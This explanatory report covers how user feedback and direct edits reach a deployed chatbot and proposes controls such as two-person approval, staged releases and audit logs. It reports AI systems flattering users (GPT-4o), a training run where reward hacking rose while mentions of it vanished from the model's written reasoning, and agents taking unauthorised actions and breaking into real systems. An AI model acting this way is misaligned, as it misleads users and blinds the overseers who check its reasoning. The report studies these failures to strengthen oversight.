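Users sometimes try an answer and find that it fails. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) tested whether users' comments carry information that AI evaluators lack. The researchers planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition in a program, and asked a model to improve each answer with or without a simulated user comment explaining the fix. They repeated the test with comments from real conversations. The last column covers only cases that the model fixed with the comment but not without it.

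| Errors and model | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | AI judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, smaller model | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The 34% success rate is poor for a choice between a repaired answer and a broken one, though it isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because the judge could also call a tie, which counted as a failure. When the larger model acted as the judge, it did worse on the faults it couldn't fix unaided. The broken versions also contained more changes of style, which seem to have appealed to the judge.

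The results for planted errors are more trustworthy than those for real conversations. Another AI model decided whether each fault was fixed. Its agreement with human checks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The simulated comments were also always correct, whereas real users are sometimes wrong. The study therefore shows that good feedback can contain information an AI judge misses, but it doesn't show how much of the public's feedback is good.

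If a company uses an AI judge to filter user feedback and keeps only the comments the judge rates as having improved the answer, it will discard many comments about faults the judge tends to miss. When several unconnected users report the same fault and the judge rejects their reports, a person should review them.

### Three experts instead of three hundred

Most of these remedies rely on experts, and there may be too few experts to rate statistically. Suppose three experts, each 90% accurate, judge the same 100 cases. Estimating each expert's accuracy from how often they agree gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the estimates can't reliably separate a good expert from a very good one. Even this level of precision assumes that the experts make independent errors. If two of them learned the same outdated rule, the calculation will rate the third as the weakest.

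Three experts can still help a good deal if the company stops trying to rank them. It should choose people with different training and have each record a judgment and a reason before seeing the other experts' answers or the AI's. If they disagree about a fact, the company should ask for sources, because a two-to-one vote is weak evidence of which answer is right.

Planted faults can reveal what all three experts miss. If each expert catches 44% of the faults, as in *EduPanel*, and their misses are independent, all three will miss about 18%. If the experts tend to miss the same faults, that share could be as high as 56%. The faults should come from real past failures where possible, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

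Suppose the three experts have time for 300 judgments. They could sensibly use 150 on random unanimous answers, with one expert judging each, and 60 on 20 planted faults that all three see. Another 60 could go to 20 high-stakes answers that all three judge separately, leaving 30 for lone dissents and user complaints that the AI grader rejected. If the experts find no errors in the 150 unanimous answers, errors they can detect probably affect fewer than 2% of unanimous answers.

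A few experts can also influence far more labels than they write. In the Skywork project, people checked a small set of preference labels, and language models labelled other pairs using the most similar checked examples. The researchers tested each new reward model against the human-checked set and collected more labels where it failed. They trained on 26 million pairs, and their best model beat the other open reward models on all seven benchmarks they used.

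The same method would spread an expert's mistake just as efficiently. Because the project's rules allowed annotators to use chatbots, some human-checked labels may also contain a chatbot's errors. For a set this influential, two experts should check each label separately, without seeing an AI's verdict, and a third should look for evidence that both are wrong.

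## Controlling how a correction reaches the live model

A company can collect honest feedback, combine it carefully and still damage its model with one decision about how to use it. Annotator statistics won't reveal that decision, because they identify people whose labels differ from other people's. For example, a developer might give too much weight to sincere ratings from users, or an employee might rewrite a chatbot's instructions, which involves no labels.

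### OpenAI's reward for pleasing users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

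A shift in weights can have this effect even if no label changes. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they talked mainly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the good results and the expert testers' impressions, and it launched the model because users had responded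 well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check on this update because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on it, and a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident without fixing this problem. The testers had the best independent evidence, but it was too vague to outweigh the favourable results.

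OpenAI watched the new model for two days after release, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night it edited the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

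### The edits to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. Grok then kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI investigated the change and reversed it.

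*xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* describes an earlier, similar incident in February, when Grok was instructed to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineering lead blamed a rogue employee, and the company reverted the change once users began pointing it out. xAI gave the same explanation both times (The Decoder, 2025).

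After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, with a log of changes, and to add checks to stop employees from editing them without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company also planned a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. The promised checks suggest that xAI had required review but had no software to enforce it. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a bad instruction sooner but doesn't stop one from going live.

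### Google's misplaced penalty

The third case was an accident in a training run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which is getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run at Google, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

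| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though cheating had increased by about a quarter.

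In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking. The penalty was meant for real cheating, and the mistake was in which text it covered, not in any supervisor's labels.

### Learning from users overnight

In all three cases a person could have stopped the change. When a model retrains itself on each day's conversations, nobody is there to do that, so its software has to decide which conversations to learn from. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested several ways of deciding, using a small model (0.6 billion parameters) that shopped in a simulated online store. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. Its starting score was 13 out of 100. The table gives averages over four or five runs.

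| Who judged the attempts | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The store's own record of success | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself | 27 | – |
| The model, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
| A separate model that read users' reactions | 23 | – |
| An improved version of that reader | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

When the model judged its own work, it reached 55 by day 7 and then lost half of that within a week. The first reader in the table was instead misled by politeness. When one simulated shopper ended with "thank you so much for trying to help me", the reader gave the top score even though the assistant had bought nothing. Three of this reader's five runs collapsed after the first night, each having learned from one to three such failures.

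The improved reader first checks whether the user gave a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best possible judge for two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. These runs learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for runs judged by the store's record. But the shortage of lessons can't be the whole explanation, because other runs held their gains for two weeks on even fewer.

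A reader can't recover information that the user never had. In a second test, the model handled customer-service requests for simulated customers who couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. Of the conversations that the improved reader accepted, 80% were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from completing 23% of exam tasks to 4% in a month. Even training only on verified successes lowered its score to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of those successes came from airline bookings and the model got worse at other tasks.

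The experiments used tiny models and simulated users. In the store, the models learned little besides how to finish a purchase, which they did on 19% of exam tasks before training and 99% after two weeks with the best judge. The experiments therefore don't show how fast a large chatbot would decay, but they give companies a reason to treat a user's thanks as evidence only when the user could check the result.

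A company also has to decide how widely to apply what it learns. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each user message into parts and compare each part with the original request. They call a part a Fix if every fully correct answer would have to satisfy it, a Spec if only some correct answers would, and a Null if it gives no reliable direction. In their example, a factual correction is a Fix, a wish for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is a Null.

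Fixes change the model's default behaviour for everyone. During training, the model learns to answer as it would if it could see the correction, while a second term in the training objective keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Specs go to a separate component that reviews each finished answer and either keeps it or suggests a refinement. Nulls change neither the model nor this component. Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks of learning from feedback.

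This sorting should stop one person's taste from becoming everybody's default, which is a real danger with a single thumbs-up reward. It protects poorly against lies because the unmodified model does the sorting. On a subject the model knows little about, it treats a confident falsehood as a Fix, which has the widest reach of the three categories.

### Six controls

Each control below stops a different failure. The delays are rough estimates for a large chatbot.

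| Control | Failure it stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Record who gave each correction and which training runs used it | Bad feedback that nobody can find and remove | Almost none |
| Hold new feedback before training | A burst of false ratings, or one misread reaction, changing the model overnight | About a week |
| Train models with and without a suspect batch | A harmful signal that looks good on average, as with GPT-4o | Days to weeks, plus the cost of the extra runs |
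| Require a second person for direct edits | A lone edit like those to Grok, or a penalty applied to the wrong text | Minutes to a day |
| Release in stages | Faults that only ordinary use reveals | One to two weeks |
| Keep a version to return to | A short mistake becoming a long one | None before release |

The record should include the account, the time, the version of the model that gave the answer, and who approved the feedback for training. It should cover settings as well as labels. If Google's record had listed the text that each penalty applied to, a reader might have spotted the word "reasoning". Nobody whose actions appear in the record should be able to edit it. Because the record ties feedback to individuals, the company needs to limit how long it keeps their names.

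Holding feedback is useful only if someone checks it in the meantime. Kongsilp tried a variant that trained only after collecting five new lessons and counted each lesson once, however many steps it contained. Two of five runs still collapsed, compared with three before. During the hold, the company can apply its caps on each account's influence, look for sudden bursts of feedback and have an expert audit sensitive subjects. The hold also delays genuine corrections, so urgent errors need a faster route through an expert.

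A hold can last far longer than planned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic and OpenAI temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that some of Anthropic's training environments were still awaiting manual review weeks later.

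The comparison has to cover combinations of changes, since OpenAI's changes looked harmless one at a time. With three changes, a company can train one model with all of them and three more that each leave one out. If the flattery disappears when the thumbs-up reward is removed, that reward was necessary to cause it. But if any two of the changes are enough to cause flattery, all four models will flatter people, and the company will have to train the remaining combinations, for eight models in total. It should judge the models with tests for targeted damage and with people who didn't provide the training feedback.

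A second person has to approve direct edits to prompts, reward weights and shared memory entries. Software should enforce this by rejecting any version that two accounts have not approved. The approver should see the model's answers to a few dozen questions before and after the edit, including some on unrelated subjects, because a short instruction can look harmless as text. For emergencies, the company can let one person restore a version that has already passed review, but new wording should still need two people. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit shows why a second approver must be on call at weekends.

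Releasing a correction in stages limits how many people a fault reaches. If OpenAI had given the new model to only 5% of users during its two days of close monitoring, the other 95% would have stayed on the old one. Detecting rare faults takes much larger stages. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. A stage of 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, but if only one affected user in 100 reports it, the company needs three million conversations for the same chance of receiving a report.

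Restoring an earlier version of a model also requires removing the bad feedback. In Kongsilp's experiment with the improved reader, one run collapsed on the first night and stayed at zero for 60 days while it kept retraining on its stored mistakes. Restoring its original weights without deleting those stored mistakes would probably have led to the same result. For the same reason, a company that withdraws a flattering model should set aside the ratings users gave it, or the company's next model may learn from them.

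The company should also compare each new version with the same old one. Kongsilp's four surviving runs lost about 38 points between day 14 and day 60, which is less than one point a night. Anyone who compared each model only with the previous night's would have mistaken the loss for random variation.

### Memory or weights

Some corrections don't need training. A company can write them into the system prompt or into a memory that the model consults, such as the revision store that Friedrich and colleagues built.

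| | Editable memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a correction | Read the entry | Test the model's behaviour, since there is no entry to read |
| Limiting it to one user | Give each user a separate store | Train a separate add-on for each user |
| Undoing it | Delete the entry | Return to an earlier version and retrain without the feedback |
| Time before a bad correction takes effect | None | Until the next training run and release |
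| Reach of a bad correction | Questions that match the entry, or every conversation for a prompt | Sometimes unrelated subjects too |

Memory is better on the first three counts, but it can be corrupted more quickly. The unauthorised edits to Grok needed no training run, so nothing delayed them. OpenAI used a similarly fast route to limit the damage from its own update. Such a route is useful to whoever controls it, so the two-person rule matters more for a shared memory than for a single preference label.

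A memory also gets harder to inspect as it grows. When Friedrich and colleagues filled their store with 398,468 entries about moral questions, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 86%. They then kept only the 29,825 entries that had helped on a separate set of questions, and accuracy stayed at 86%. At ten seconds an entry, one person would need about 1,100 hours to read the full store and 83 to read the smaller one. Adding about 3,000 entries on questions the store didn't cover raised accuracy to 91%. Those entries were correct, but an attacker who found the same gaps could presumably fill them with false ones.

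Private memories confine most mistakes to the user who made them, though those mistakes can still harm that user. OpenAI found that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A company should use private memory for personal preferences and a reviewed shared memory for facts that change, such as who holds an office. Friedrich and colleagues argue that users shouldn't be able to overwrite some values through a memory, and that changing these values should require an organised update of the weights. Safety rules should be protected in the same way, because training is slow, which gives other people time to object.

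### When the approvers act in bad faith

Two-person approval assumes that the second person is honest and paying attention. Suppose 100 employees can approve edits and three of them are colluding. If the one who proposes an edit can choose the approver, they can pick an accomplice, and the rule won't stop them. If software picks the approver at random from the other 99, the chance of getting an accomplice is about 2%. But someone who can submit the same edit 50 times, with a new random approver each time, has a 64% chance of reaching an accomplice. A rejected edit should therefore go back to the same approver when it is resubmitted, and repeated rejections should go to a manager.

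Inattention is probably a larger risk than accomplices. If honest approvers overlook a well-disguised edit 30% of the time, it passes on the first attempt about 31% of the time, and the accomplices account for only a small part of that. A company can measure how often approvers miss bad edits by occasionally submitting harmless test edits that they should reject.

Separation of duties means that different people propose a change, approve it, release it and keep the log. An attacker then needs more accomplices, and a person who approves a bad edit can't also erase the evidence. It doesn't help when the order comes from someone with authority over all of them. If the head of a company wants a chatbot to favour a politician, all of these people may comply, and the log will show a properly approved change.

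Outside review is the main remedy for that, and preparing for it can also reveal cases a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins to real systems. While gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI had already published a METR review of its own incident.

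Anthropic was looking for its own mistakes and chose to share what it found. A company acting in bad faith could give reviewers only the logs that make it look good, so reviewers should draw their own samples from logs the company can't alter. They also need access to reward weights and training data, because a published system prompt doesn't show either. In the Grok case, outsiders could see the bad answers but had to rely on xAI's claim that the edits were unauthorised.

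Reviews like these take weeks, which is too long to wait before every prompt change. Reviewers can instead examine major releases in advance and a random sample of smaller edits afterwards. But a company that dislikes their findings can go ahead with a release anyway, unless the reviewers have the contractual or legal power to stop it.
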